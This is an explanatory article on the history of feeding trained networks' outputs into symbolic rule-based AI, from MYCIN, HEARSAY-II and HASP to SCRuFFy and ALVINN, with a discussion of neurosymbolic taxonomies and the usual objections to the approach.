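# Machine learning as a perceptual front end to Good Old-Fashioned AI: the history of the idea and its recurring objections

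## What does it mean to put machine learning in front of rules?

Putting machine learning in front of rules means building an artificial intelligence system from two kinds of program. The first, trained on examples, turns raw data such as a camera image, a sound recording or a page of text into a short list of statements about what it contains. The second applies explicit, human-readable rules to those statements to work out a conclusion or an action. The rule-based part comes from an older tradition, which the philosopher John Haugeland named "Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence", or GOFAI, in 1985.

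Versions of the plan go back to the 1970s, when engineers built the perceptual front end by hand. Trained networks began to replace these hand-built front ends around 1990. The plan is now one branch of neurosymbolic AI, the field that combines neural networks with explicit symbolic reasoning.

### Symbols, rules and networks

In this setting, a symbol is a discrete token with an assigned meaning, such as PEDESTRIAN or FEVER. A rule is an if-then statement that derives new symbols, or an action, from existing symbols. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (Saker, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "if x is a square, then x is a rectangle", which anyone can read, dispute or change.

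An expert system is a program that applies such rules, taken from human specialists, to a narrow field. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that diagnosed blood infections, had about 450 rules. Physicians typed in the patient's history and laboratory results, so the program only had to reason from observations that people had already made.

A neural network stores what it has learned in a very different form, as numerical weights on the connections between many simple units. Each unit adds up the weighted numbers it receives from other units and passes on a new number. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the right answer for each example and repeatedly adjusts the weights a little until the errors shrink. The trained network may work very well, but as Saker and colleagues point out, people cannot readily recognise what the weights represent.

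A classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of categories, normally with a score. It is an obvious way to connect raw data to rules, because the label it outputs can serve as a symbol in those rules.

### From a camera image to STOP

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a car with a dashboard camera throughout its introduction to the subject. The camera produces a grid of pixel values, and a trained network uses them to compute a number for each symbol on a short list, such as 0.9 for PEDESTRIAN and 0.2 for RED_LIGHT. The network is the front end, the part of the system that turns raw input into symbols.

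The list of permitted symbols, with or without probabilities, is the interface, and the rest of the system receives no other information about the street. If the list has no symbol for a cyclist, the rest of the system cannot treat cyclists differently from an empty road.

On the other side of the interface sits the rule-based reasoner. Here it holds a single rule: if PEDESTRIAN or RED_LIGHT, then STOP.

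The simplest way to connect the parts is a cut-off that treats every symbol scoring above 0.5 as true and every other symbol as false. PEDESTRIAN becomes true, the rule applies, and the reasoner derives STOP. The cut-off discards the 0.9 score, so a score of 0.51 would have had the same effect.

The alternative is to keep the numbers. Marconato and colleagues call the front end a "concept extractor" and write it as p(c | x), the probability of a particular combination c of true and false symbols given the image x. They call the reasoner an "inference layer" and write it as p(y | c; K), the probability of an action y given those symbols and the rules K. Multiplying the two and adding up over every possible combination gives the probability of the action given the image:

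p(y | x) = Σ_c p(y | c; K) · p(c | x)

With two symbols there are four combinations. If the two are independent of each other given the image, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Combination | Probability | Action under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian and red light | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | STOP |
| Pedestrian only | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | STOP |
| Red light only | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | STOP |
| Neither | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | no reason to stop |

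The probability that the car should stop is therefore 0.92. Keeping the probabilities makes no difference here, since the car brakes either way. But on a foggy evening, the network might return only 0.4 for PEDESTRIAN and close to zero for RED_LIGHT. A system with a cut-off at 0.5 would ignore the pedestrian and drive on. A system that keeps the probabilities would calculate a 40 percent chance that it should stop, and its designers can set it to brake at a much lower probability than that.

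The interface between the learned part and the rules now commonly consists of probabilities over discrete symbols, according to *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026). *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty* (Wu and Yu, 2025) describes a robot system that works this way. Its "perceptual front-end" turns a view of a table holding three to ten objects into statements about them, each with a confidence. A symbolic planner then chooses the robot's actions, first gathering more information when confidence is low. On 10,047 simulated scenes, the statements reached an F1 score of 0.68, where 1 would mean no false statements and no missed ones. The planner therefore has to handle many errors even in these simple scenes.

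Writers on this subject do not use "front end" and "back end" consistently. In *Towards Deep Symbolic Reinforcement Learning*, Garnelo, Arulkumaran and Shanahan (2016) propose nearly the same arrangement for a program that learns to play a simple video game, but they call the network that turns pixels into symbols the neural "back end" and the part that chooses moves the symbolic "front end". In one passage they also call the network a "neural front end". They seem to count from the side where the program acts, while most engineers count from the side where data comes in. The design itself also differs from an expert system, because its symbolic half learns its policy from rewards rather than getting its rules from people.

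### What GOFAI claimed

Haugeland introduced the term GOFAI in *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* and attached two claims to it. The first is that people deal with things intelligently because they can think about them reasonably, including unconsciously. The second is that this capacity for reasonable thought amounts to manipulating symbols internally and automatically. Both claims concern what intelligence is rather than how to program it. In an interview with Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), Haugeland explained that the approach was "old-fashioned" because by the mid-1980s it was losing its dominance and many younger scientists were moving to neural networks.

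The best-known statement of the underlying idea, Newell and Simon's *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), is older than the label. It defines symbols as physical patterns that can occur as parts of larger structures, called expressions. A physical symbol system is a machine that contains a changing collection of expressions and processes that create, modify, reproduce and destroy them. An expression "designates" an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. By this test, PEDESTRIAN designates the person in the road only if the car's behaviour depends on that person.

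Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis is that a physical symbol system has the "necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence. They offered this as an empirical hypothesis that could be false.

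Using a learned front end doesn't require either half of the hypothesis to be true. It requires only that rules over symbols can do the reasoning well once something else has supplied the symbols, so someone who thinks the hypothesis is plainly wrong about human minds could still build the car.

This makes "a front end to GOFAI" a slightly awkward phrase. Haugeland was asking whether symbol manipulation alone is enough for general intelligence, so GOFAI in the original sense excludes hybrids with neural networks. It also excludes ordinary expert systems, because Haugeland set aside commercial programs that made no claim about psychology. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, objected to that omission. McCarthy (1987), in *Review of John Haugland's Artificial Intelligence*, also denied that GOFAI rests on a theory of what intelligence is. McCarthy thought it needed only the claim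 that a computer can produce intelligent behaviour. The computer scientist Drew McDermott went further in 2015, calling Haugeland's description incoherent and the whole category a myth.

Most people use the term "GOFAI" more loosely. Boden (2014), in *GOFAI*, treats it as a label for classical, symbolic AI, and warns only against using "AI" as if it meant nothing else. A learned front end can be attached to GOFAI in this looser sense. This means adopting explicit symbols, rules and search as methods, without the thesis about the mind.

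Haugeland also identified the gap that the front end is supposed to fill. In the interview with Pagondiotis, he said that GOFAI had treated perception and skilled action as mere input and output "interfaces" to the symbol-manipulating system, and so as no part of the problem. He thought the real reason for this neglect was that nobody had any serious idea how to build them. Machine learning eventually provided a way to build the perceptual part, but Haugeland doubted that perception could be added to a symbolic system as a separate part.

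### Other ways to combine networks and symbols

Putting machine learning in front of rules is easy to confuse with other ways of combining the two. The usual classification of these hybrids comes from the computer scientist Henry Kautz, who sorted them in a 2020 lecture by how the two parts connect. The lecture had five categories, and *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a later version with six.

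| Kautz's label | How the parts connect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Symbolic Neuro Symbolic | Symbols go in and come out, and a network does everything in between | A network that translates text |
| 2. Symbolic[Neuro] | A symbolic problem solver uses a network as a subroutine | AlphaGo |
| 3. Neuro → Symbolic | A network passes its output to a symbolic reasoner | The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, which answers questions about images |
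| 4. Neuro: Symbolic → Neuro | Symbolic rules shape the training of a network | A network trained to do symbolic mathematics |
| 5. Neuro_Symbolic | Designers encode rules in a network's weights and training objective | Logic Tensor Networks |
| 6. Neuro[Symbolic] | A network contains symbolic reasoning and uses it when needed | None, according to Kautz |

The car in the example belongs in the third row. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, shows why the second row is different. A Go position is already symbolic, since each point on the board is black, white or empty, so there is nothing to perceive. AlphaGo's networks suggest promising moves and estimate who is winning, and a search procedure uses both to decide which lines of play to explore. The search uses the networks throughout, whereas a perceptual front end does its work before the reasoning starts.

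In the last row, the network controls the process. The closest current example is a language model that hands part of a problem to a solver or proof checker and then continues with the result. Marra and colleagues describe such tools as already central to the leading models. It is less clear how many of these systems should be called neurosymbolic. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) mention a dispute over whether giving a model a Python interpreter counts in the same way as giving it a logic solver, but they don't resolve it.

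Other boundaries between the categories are unclear too. Kautz put the self-driving cars of 2020 in the second row because he considered the recogniser a subroutine of the driving program. The same car could fit in either row, depending on which part is treated as the main program. When Saker and colleagues sorted 43 papers from leading conferences into the five original categories, they found the descriptions somewhat ambiguous and placed two papers in two categories each. Thirteen papers had a network feeding a symbolic reasoner, which tied for the largest group, so the front-end arrangement was popular around 2020 but not standard.

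### Why the division appealed

Much of the appeal is a division of labour between learning and rules. Nobody knows how to write rules that find a pedestrian in a grid of pixels. Belle and Marcus, who argue for hybrid systems, illustrate the scale of the problem with a black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels, which allows 2²⁵⁶ different pictures, a number with 78 digits. A network can learn from examples which of those pictures belong together, but it can't guarantee that its output will obey a constraint, such as never driving on when someone is in the road. The constraint can be written as an explicit rule, which the reasoner applies every time it receives the relevant symbol.

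The other attraction is that people can read the rules and therefore change them. For cases such as the car becoming an ambulance, Marconato and colleagues add an exception that lets the vehicle proceed in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the street. This adds one line to the reasoner's rules. The front end needs no new training, provided that EMERGENCY is already on the list of symbols or comes from elsewhere, such as a dashboard switch.

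Readable rules also let an engineer look up which symbols were present and which rule applied when the car stopped, and correct a wrong symbol by hand. However, Marra and colleagues note that such an explanation is faithful to the symbolic computation but does not explain how the network produced its symbols. For example, "The car stopped because PEDESTRIAN was true" does not explain what in the picture led the network to set PEDESTRIAN to true.

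Four objections to the plan recur. The first is that rules are brittle, meaning they fail abruptly on cases their writers did not foresee. The second is that rules are slow and expensive to write, because someone has to learn what specialists know and put it into if-then form. The third is that symbols may mean something only to the people who read them. A network can attach the name PEDESTRIAN to the wrong thing while the car still stops at the right moments. The fourth is that perception and reasoning depend on each other too closely to separate. *A Fully Differentiable Neuro-Soft-Symbolic Framework for Perceptual Task Planning* (2026) puts this last objection in engineering terms, arguing that once the front end has committed to a set of symbols, later planning cannot correct a mistake in perception.

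## How did the early expert systems get symbols from signals?

The early expert systems got their symbols mainly from people, or from code that engineers had written by hand for one kind of signal. MYCIN relied entirely on the physician using it. *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* reproduces a session about a 34-year-old man with signs of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. The program asked the doctor 43 questions, including whether the patient had a rash or an abnormal chest X-ray. To answer the X-ray question, somebody had to look at the film and judge it, and MYCIN received only the word NO.

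The doctor could also type UNKNOWN, or add a certainty from 1 to 10 in brackets. MYCIN treated an answer without a number as completely certain. It could receive graded symbols, like PEDESTRIAN with its 0.9 in the car example, but the number came from a doctor's opinion.

### How MYCIN used a doctor's answers

In *Details of the Consultation System*, Shortliffe (1976) describes the program in 1975, when it had 200 rules, fewer than half as many as it had later. The interface consisted of 65 "clinical parameters", such as the site of a culture or the shape of a bacterium. Most had a fixed range of values: yes or no, a number, or an item from a list.

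Under one MYCIN rule, if a bacterium is gram-negative (it does not hold a standard laboratory stain), rod-shaped and able to grow in air, there is evidence of strength 0.8 that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 for definitely false to +1 for definitely true. Suppose the certainty is 1.0 that the bacterium is gram-negative, 0.8 that it is rod-shaped and 0.6 that it grows in air. MYCIN takes the lowest value, 0.6, as the certainty that all three conditions hold and multiplies it by the rule's 0.8, which gives 0.48 for the conclusion.

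MYCIN worked backwards from a single goal rule: if some organism needs treatment, find the best drugs for it. To test that condition, it looked for rules that could settle it, then for rules that could settle the conditions of those rules, and so on. When it reached a fact that no rule could supply, such as the site of a culture, it printed a question for the doctor. Shortliffe reversed this order for laboratory results, because a laboratory report is better evidence than an inference. For these, the program printed the question first and used its rules only if the doctor did not know the answer.

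The reasoner determined which observations the front end had to make. The doctor could type WHY to see the rule that had prompted a question. A network that scores every camera image on the same list of categories gets no guidance from a reasoner about which observations to make.

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested the program on ten difficult cases of meningitis, which a physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose from hospital records. MYCIN, five infectious-disease specialists from the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student all prescribed drugs from the same written summaries. The treatment each patient had actually received was added as a tenth prescription. Eight outside specialists then graded the prescriptions without knowing who had written which, or that one of the prescribers was a program.

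The graders found 65 percent of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, against an average of 55.5 percent for the five faculty specialists and 30 percent for the student. The best specialist scored 62.5 percent, two ratings out of 80 behind MYCIN. The student's prescriptions failed to cover a treatable germ in three of the ten cases, and MYCIN's in none.

The test used only ten cases and, because it relied on written summaries, did not assess perception. Still, MYCIN's rules offered some protection against careless observation. In one case, a purple rash pointed to meningococcal infection. Yu and colleagues note that MYCIN would have recommended treatment for the infection even if the examining doctor had missed the rash, because the patient's age and spinal fluid results were enough.

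### Instruments and hand-written vision

According to Newell's *Foreword* to a book about MYCIN, people in the laboratory that produced MYCIN regarded an older program, DENDRAL, as the original expert system. DENDRAL worked out the structure of organic molecules from mass spectra. The instrument did most of the work of turning a physical sample into discrete data. A mass spectrometer breaks a sample's molecules into charged fragments and measures how much there is at each mass, so its output is already a list of numbered peaks. DENDRAL systematically generated possible structures and discarded those that did not fit. Its builders put some of the chemists' knowledge of spectrometry into rules and considerably more into ordinary program code.

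Shakey, a wheeled robot that the Stanford Research Institute developed between 1966 and 1972, had a harder kind of input, images from a television camera. It moved through a few rooms containing large, plain blocks. Hand-written vision programs located the walls and blocks by looking for straight edges in the images. The robot stored the results as logical statements, for example that a certain box was in a certain room. A planning program called STRIPS then searched for a sequence of actions, such as going through a doorway and pushing a box, that would make a goal statement true.

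Shakey used the same arrangement as the car with the dashboard camera, but with hand-written code instead of a trained network. It depended on surroundings simple enough for edge-finding to work. Shakey's designers could simplify the rooms, but engineers working on speech or sonar had to work with the signals they received.

### HEARSAY-II and the blackboard

In 1971 a study group proposed a five-year programme on speech understanding, which the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) funded. The group wanted a system that would accept connected speech from many cooperative speakers in a quiet room, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and an artificially restricted grammar. The system was to misunderstand fewer than 10 percent of sentences.

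*The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) describes one of the systems from the programme at Carnegie Mellon University. HEARSAY-II answered spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts. Its central part was the blackboard, a shared database of hypotheses about what the speaker had said. The hypotheses were arranged in levels, from short segments of sound through syllables and words to phrases. Each had a label, a start and end time and a credibility rating from 0 to 100, and competing hypotheses could cover the same stretch of sound.

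Separate programs called knowledge sources turned segments into syllables, looked up words containing those syllables, and checked grammar. Each had a condition, such as the appearance of a new syllable, and an action that added or changed hypotheses on the blackboard. Knowledge sources never called one another directly. Many actions were usually possible at once, so a scheduler estimated how useful each would be and ran the most promising one first.

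Erman and colleagues follow a 2.25-second recording of one question through the system: "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" The first knowledge source cut the recording into segments and compared each with templates for 98 speech sounds. Two more built syllables and then words, producing 90 word hypotheses. Four of these were correct ("are", "by", "and", "Feldman"). The words "any" and "Feigenbaum" were missing.

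The system used the grammar to find the missing words. It had formed the phrase "and Feldman" at the end of the recording, and the grammar allowed 100 words immediately before that phrase. A knowledge source compared each of the 100 with the stored sound segments and rejected 76. "Feigenbaum" scored highest among the remaining 24.

The system proposed "any" in the same way, as a word that could follow "are", but rated it 65, well below the 85 it gave "Reddy", the surname of one of the system's builders. It later joined "are any", the correct phrase, to "by Feigenbaum and Feldman", which made a grammatical sentence covering the whole recording. It kept trying to extend "are Reddy" for a while, found nothing better and stopped.

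Two experiments support this approach. In one, Erman and colleagues replaced the scheduler with a procedure that ran every available action in rounds. The share of sentences with at least one wrong word rose from 29 to 48 percent, and processing took more than twice as long. In the other, the error rate was 33 percent when the system started from the most credible word sequences anywhere in the recording, and 53 percent when it worked strictly from left to right.

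The same flexibility did harm at the lower levels. An earlier version of HEARSAY-II passed promising segments and syllables up and down as soon as they appeared, but their ratings were too inaccurate to guide the search. The final version therefore always completed the segments first, then the syllables, then the first set of words. Its ratings became good enough to choose what to do next only once it had sequences of several words. The system thus began with a one-way front end, though its higher levels could return to the stored segments to test a particular word.

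### Harpy's single network

Carnegie Mellon's other system, Harpy, had the same task, the same 1,011-word vocabulary and the same program for segmenting the sound, but no blackboard. Before any speech arrived, a compiler built one network of 15,000 nodes from the grammar, the possible pronunciations of each word and rules about how sounds change where words meet. This took 13 hours of computer time. Every path through the network represented a permitted sentence as a series of speech sounds.

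To recognise a sentence, Harpy searched for the path that best matched the recording. It moved through the segments from left to right, and at each one it kept every partial path whose score was close enough to the best and dropped the rest. This method, called beam search, kept more paths where the sound was ambiguous than where one path was clearly ahead. Harpy typically had to match only about 3 percent of the nodes.

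In the final comparison of 1976, a semantic error meant that a system misunderstood the request, even if it recognised some of the words. The company Bolt Beranek and Newman built HWIM ("Hear What I Mean"), and the System Development Corporation (SDC) built the fourth system.

| System | Test sentences | Speakers | Semantic errors | Million instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
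| Harpy | 184 | 5 | 5% | 28 |
| HEARSAY-II | 22 | 1 | 9% or 26%, depending on the grammar | 85 |
| HWIM | 124 | 3 | 56% | 500 |
| SDC | 54 | 1 | 76% | 92 |

Harpy was the only system that clearly met the 1971 targets. The bottom two rows are hard to compare with the top two because HWIM and the SDC system worked on different tasks with looser grammars. In HWIM's language, an average of 196 words could come next, compared with 33 in Harpy's. HEARSAY-II's 9 percent error rate comes from two mistakes in 22 sentences. Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* reports a 16 percent error rate for HEARSAY-II on about 100 sentences with the simple grammar, even though those sentences came from the system's training data.

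Erman and colleagues give three reasons why Harpy outperformed their own system, HEARSAY-II. Harpy's compiled network was so efficient that it could keep doubtful paths under consideration for longer, and so discarded the right one less often. It had better rules for the sounds at word boundaries. Its builders had also tuned it more, partly because each test run took less computation. Only the first reason concerns the design, so the comparison does not show how much the blackboard hurt HEARSAY-II's performance.

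Harpy still contained a hand-written grammar and dictionary, but it did not separate recognising words from checking grammar, since a single score along each path covered both. Erman and colleagues thought this suited small, rigid languages and expected difficulties with more complex knowledge, although later speech recognition systems took Harpy's approach much further.

### Finding ships in sonar data

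*Signal-to-Symbol Transformation* (Nii, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1982) describes the blackboard's second major test, HASP and its successor SIAP. These systems interpreted sound from underwater microphones to find and identify ships, above all submarines. ARPA supported the work because conventional statistical processing of so much ocean data looked too expensive. Much of the knowledge in the systems' rules came from a recently retired military officer.

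A ship's propellers, shafts and engines give off steady frequencies. These appear as vertical lines on a sonogram, a chart of frequency against time, and trained analysts can recognise classes of ship from the pattern. This is harder when several ships share a channel, because their lines mix. Analysts then use what they know about types of ship to decide which lines belong together, rather than separating the ships before classifying them.

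This ruled out a simple sequence of steps. The team also took most of a year to establish that they could not "DENDRALize" the problem, their term for generating all possible answers and pruning them. They adopted the HEARSAY-II design instead.

HASP's blackboard started with line segments. Rules joined segments into lines, and lines into harmonic sets, whose frequencies are multiples of one base frequency. Further rules assigned each harmonic set to a source, such as a propeller, and grouped sources into vessels. Under one rule, if "Characteristics of a Harmonic set match another set on another channel", then "Both sets are coming from the same source with confidence of .6". The specialists themselves estimated these confidence weights.

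In a sample run, a new line segment matched none of the known lines, so HASP created a new line, harmonic set and source for it. Using another rule, the program found that the frequencies of this source and an earlier one were in a known mechanical ratio, like those of a ship's shaft and propeller, so it assigned both sources to one vessel. The evidence now favoured a class of ship code-named Cherry (weight 8.4) over Iris (6.9), Tulip (6.2) and Poppy (4.8).

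HASP then worked down from its hypothesis about the vessel to predict new data. If the vessel was a Cherry, its propeller should show a further acoustic property that had not yet appeared. HASP added this property to a list of expectations, along with the vessel's predicted position at the next time step. When later data met an expectation, the program called the knowledge source that had posted it, which could then strengthen the hypothesis. Expectations could also come from outside information. If an intelligence report placed a Rose-class ship nearby and HASP detected one source that might belong to it, a rule added the ship's other sources to the expectations.

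Most inferences in HASP ran upwards from the data. Nii and colleagues recommend relying more on expectations when a signal is faint and noisy, but they warn that programs that do this are prone to "finding what is being looked for" and advise adding strong checks.

### When a program replaced the person

For HASP, people studied the sonograms, picked out the line segments and described their features. The program started from those descriptions and, as Nii and colleagues put it, "never saw real signals". SIAP, which began in 1976, was an attempt to automate the work these people did.

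The sponsor required the team to use signal-processing software that another contractor had developed for a different purpose. The software smoothed away many of the clues that HASP had depended on and tended to break one wide line into several narrow, adjacent ones. The lines alone did not show whether they were fragments of one line or separate lines, because that depended on which sources and ships were present. The team therefore added a knowledge source that regrouped the lines using the hypotheses already on the blackboard.

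Nii and colleagues wanted to go further and use the current picture of the sea to adjust the front end's detection thresholds. They also wanted rules to decide when a computationally demanding signal-processing method was worth running. They built only a rudimentary version of the second idea, but report that it clearly helped.

The MITRE Corporation, a research contractor, compared the system with two expert sonar analysts in three experiments between December 1976 and March 1978:

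- The first used data derived from real ocean events and tested whether the program could detect and classify vessels. For a restricted scene, MITRE judged its results comparable to those of an expert.
- The second required it to combine several microphone arrays over three hours. MITRE concluded that it had understood the scene as well as one analyst and more thoroughly than the other.
- The third tested the new automatic front end. The program's description of the scene was again very similar to the analysts', except that it reported significantly more contacts.

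A later experiment traced the extra contacts, ships that the analysts had not reported, to the fragmented lines. The perceptual error had passed through the levels of the blackboard. Additional hand-written rules for forming lines, specific to the faults of that front end, then removed nearly all of the extra contacts.

The MITRE results are encouraging but limited, because the comparison involved only two analysts and Nii and colleagues quote MITRE's conclusions without giving error rates. Their claim that knowledge-based reasoning could cut computing costs by a factor of 100 to 1,000 is an estimate.

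### What remained for learning

MYCIN and HASP performed at about the level of specialists when people had prepared their input. Getting the first symbols from a raw signal was much less reliable. HEARSAY-II's initial word search found only about 75 percent of the words spoken. When it did find the correct word, it ranked it, on average, between fourth and fifth against about 20 wrong candidates for the same stretch of sound. Grammar could correct much of this error because the permitted sentences were so restricted.

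Some of the front end was already learned. The 98 sound templates in HEARSAY-II came from hand-labelled recordings of the particular speaker. A separate training program derived the syllable-recognition rules and their probabilities from other labelled recordings. Harpy also needed about 20 training sentences from each new speaker.

The engineers still chose the list of speech sounds, the levels between sound and sentence, and the four acoustic measurements that the segmenter used. People also had to mark by hand where each sound began and ended in the training recordings. For sonar, engineers wrote one rule at a time for joining fragments into lines, after seeing what went wrong.

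## How did the first trained networks feed expert systems?

The first trained networks fed expert systems by scoring a signal against a short list of known classes. Hand-written code then turned the scores into statements that the expert system's rules could use. This became practical after 1986, when backpropagation became widely known. This training method calculates how much each weight contributed to an error, including the weights in layers between the input and the output. With enough labelled recordings, an engineer could train a network to recognise a signal instead of writing the recognition rules by hand.

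At the time, researchers called neural networks "connectionist" systems. Most treated connectionism and symbolic AI as alternatives and tried to extend one to handle the other's tasks, but a few began to combine them.

### Which tasks suited a network

In 1989 the AI researcher Luc Steels argued that the task should determine whether to use a network or an expert system. *Integrating Neural Network and Expert Reasoning* (Hendler and Dickens, 1991) lists five criteria Steels gave for using a statistical classifier, such as a trained network. James Hendler, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, concluded that classifying sensor signals met all five and that deciding what to do about them met none.

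| Steels's criterion | Classifying a sensor signal | Deciding what to do |
|---|---|---|
| Observations are cheap | A sensor delivers data cheaply and quickly | A decision may depend on a long history of readings |
| Some features of a class may be missing | Nobody can fully specify the features, so the system has to learn them | Every sign may have to be present before an expensive repair |
| The designer knows all the classes in advance | Engineers want to match signals to known categories | Some possible problems may be unknown |
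| The categories are statistical | Classes depend on correlations between many features | Recognising a problem often depends on context |
| The classes need little or no hierarchy | Engineers typically use a flat list | Decisions often use a hierarchy |

Laboratory tests take time and money, which helps explain why MYCIN prompted users only for facts that its rules needed. A microphone on a machine, by contrast, supplies data constantly, whether or not anyone needs it.

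### SCRuFFy and the underwater welder

Hendler and Leonard Dickens put this division of labour into practice in SCRuFFy, short for "Signals, Connections and Rules: Fun For everyone". Their example was an underwater welding robot that the system monitored by sound. Each reading went through five steps:

1. A signal-processing program turned the sound into a list of 128 numbers.
2. A network, already trained by backpropagation on known signals, turned the list into four scores. Score A stood for normal welding, and B, C and D for three known faults.
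3. A "temporal pattern matcher" stored the scores and compared them with those from earlier readings.
4. When the matcher found a pattern, such as a rising fault score, it posted a statement on a blackboard like those in HEARSAY-II and HASP.
5. An expert system read the blackboard and applied its rules. It also had the water's temperature and depth, which it received at the start.

The interface was therefore the set of statements that the matcher could post, and the expert system did not use the four scores directly. Those scores did not add up to 1, so they were not probabilities like those in the car example.

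Hendler and Dickens print part of a run in which a fault called "streaming" develops. Score B represents this fault.

| Reading | A | B | C | D | Matcher's finding | Response of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | .9296 | .0145 | .0759 | .0465 | A highest, no fault score rising | None needed |
| After several normal readings | .9405 | .0323 | .005 | .2729 | A highest, B rising | Wait |
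| Next | .9227 | .2279 | .0311 | .0148 | A highest, B rising | Lower the temperature setting from 40 to 39.8 |
| Next | .4158 | .5424 | .2176 | .0037 | B highest | Lower it from 39.8 to 37.3 |

When the network's score for fault B first rose, the rules made no correction, because the network sometimes made mistakes and a single rise could be an error. When the score rose again, the rules made a small correction. By the last reading, B had the highest score and the rules had already corrected for it once, so they treated the fault as more than a passing disturbance and made a second correction more than twelve times as large as the first.

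### Why the matcher looked for trends

A program that used a cut-off of 0.5, as in the car example, or picked the highest score would have reported nothing about streaming until the last reading. Hendler and Dickens wanted to avoid this delay because a controller that waits until a fault dominates may have only drastic corrections left. A rising score can justify a mild correction while normal welding still scores highest.

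People still had to write the patterns. In one sample rule, if B is the highest score and some other score has been falling recently, the matcher posts CARBON-LEAKAGE with the current time. The user sets how many readings count as "recent". Training replaced the hand-written recognition of sounds, but a person still decided which changes in the scores deserved a name. (In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made a more ambitious proposal, that trained classifiers could help to give symbols their meaning.)

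The printed run shows how much the matcher's output depended on these patterns. In the second row, D scored .2729, more than eight times B's score, yet the matcher reported only B. D's score dropped in the next reading, so it may have been noise, but Hendler and Dickens do not explain why D triggered nothing.

The run was a demonstration, not a test of control. A simulator supplied real recordings in an order chosen to produce particular behaviour, and SCRuFFy only printed messages about what it would do, so the run cannot show whether a lower temperature would have stopped the streaming. Hendler and Dickens give no error rate for the network and do not compare SCRuFFy with a simpler controller.

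Hendler and Dickens considered the one-way design "quite a limitation". Information passed from the sound to the rules, but the rules could not change how the earlier steps worked. For example, when B first rose, the expert system could not tell the matcher to look for different patterns. They planned to add this ability and to let the expert system adjust the network's training settings or even its structure. The sonar team had wanted similar feedback to their own front end.

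In *Linking Symbolic and Subsymbolic Computing*, Wilson and Hendler (1993) took up part of this plan by placing a symbolic "supervisor" between each network and the rest of the system. The supervisor was meant to monitor and control the network and interpret its output.

### Rules that chose between driving networks

Carnegie Mellon University's ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Net) controlled a real vehicle. *Combining artificial neural networks and symbolic processing for autonomous robot guidance* (Pomerleau, Gowdy and Thorpe, 1991) describes a system that joined several ALVINN networks to a symbolic map. *Second Annual Report for Perception for Outdoor Navigation* (Thorpe and Kanade, 1991) includes a version of the same work.

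Each network took an image of 30 by 32 pixels, passed it through five intermediate units and produced a pattern of activity across 30 output units, which represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. To train a network, a person drove for about five minutes at six miles per hour while backpropagation adjusted the weights to make the network's output match the driver's steering. Because a careful driver rarely demonstrates how to recover from a mistake, the software also shifted and rotated each image, as if the vehicle were in the wrong place, and changed the correct steering direction to suit. The trained network could drive at 20 miles per hour, the vehicle's top speed.

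A network trained on one type of road often steered off other types, and no network could determine which turn led to a destination. The team therefore trained separate networks for several types of road and one for avoiding obstacles. A rule-based program, the arbitrator, chose which network would steer.

The arbitrator got most of its symbols from a map. The team drove the roads beforehand to record their layout and landmarks such as mailboxes. A person then added "alarms" to the map, mostly lines across the road, which acted as rules triggered by the vehicle's location. For example, when the vehicle crossed an alarm at the start of a two-lane road, the map program sent the arbitrator a message that a two-lane road was beginning, and the arbitrator switched to the two-lane network.

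Thorpe and Kanade would have preferred conditions based on perception. Their ideal system would read the street sign at a junction and recognise the new type of road, but they considered this beyond the state of the art. Instead, the vehicle tracked its position with an inertial navigation system, which was wrong by about 1 percent of the distance travelled, and corrected the error using the recorded landmarks.

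The system drove half a mile through a suburban neighbourhood from one house to another. It negotiated three intersections, swerved around parked cars and stopped one metre from its destination. The result was impressive, but Thorpe and Kanade describe only one route and do not say how many attempts failed.

For most of that drive, the networks turned images into steering commands and did not provide symbols. The obstacle network was a partial exception. The arbitrator gave it little weight when its output was straight ahead, but a sharp turn counted as evidence of an obstacle, and a rule then let that network steer.

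A later experiment came closer to a perceptual front end. At a junction, a road-following network's output had a peak for each possible road, and the vehicle could swing between them until it left the road. In the experiment, when the map predicted a junction, the arbitrator checked for multiple peaks. These indicated that the vehicle had arrived, so the arbitrator corrected the vehicle's position on the map and then used the planned route to choose between the peaks. Thorpe and Kanade report preliminary success but give no figures.

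They also argued that combining the networks with rules made the system easier to extend. An engineer could train a new network on its own and add it by writing rules for when it should steer. Other researchers had trained an additional network to combine the specialized networks, but adding a specialized network then meant retraining the combining network on examples from every type of road.

### Gallant's networks in place of rules

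Stephen Gallant of Northeastern University replaced the rules of an expert system with a network. In Gallant's MACIE ("MAtrix Controlled Inference Engine"), the knowledge base was a table of connection weights that a program had learned from examples. Gallant wanted to avoid the slow and expensive work of getting rules from specialists (*Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy*, 1987). An overview of these "connectionist expert systems" followed in 1988.

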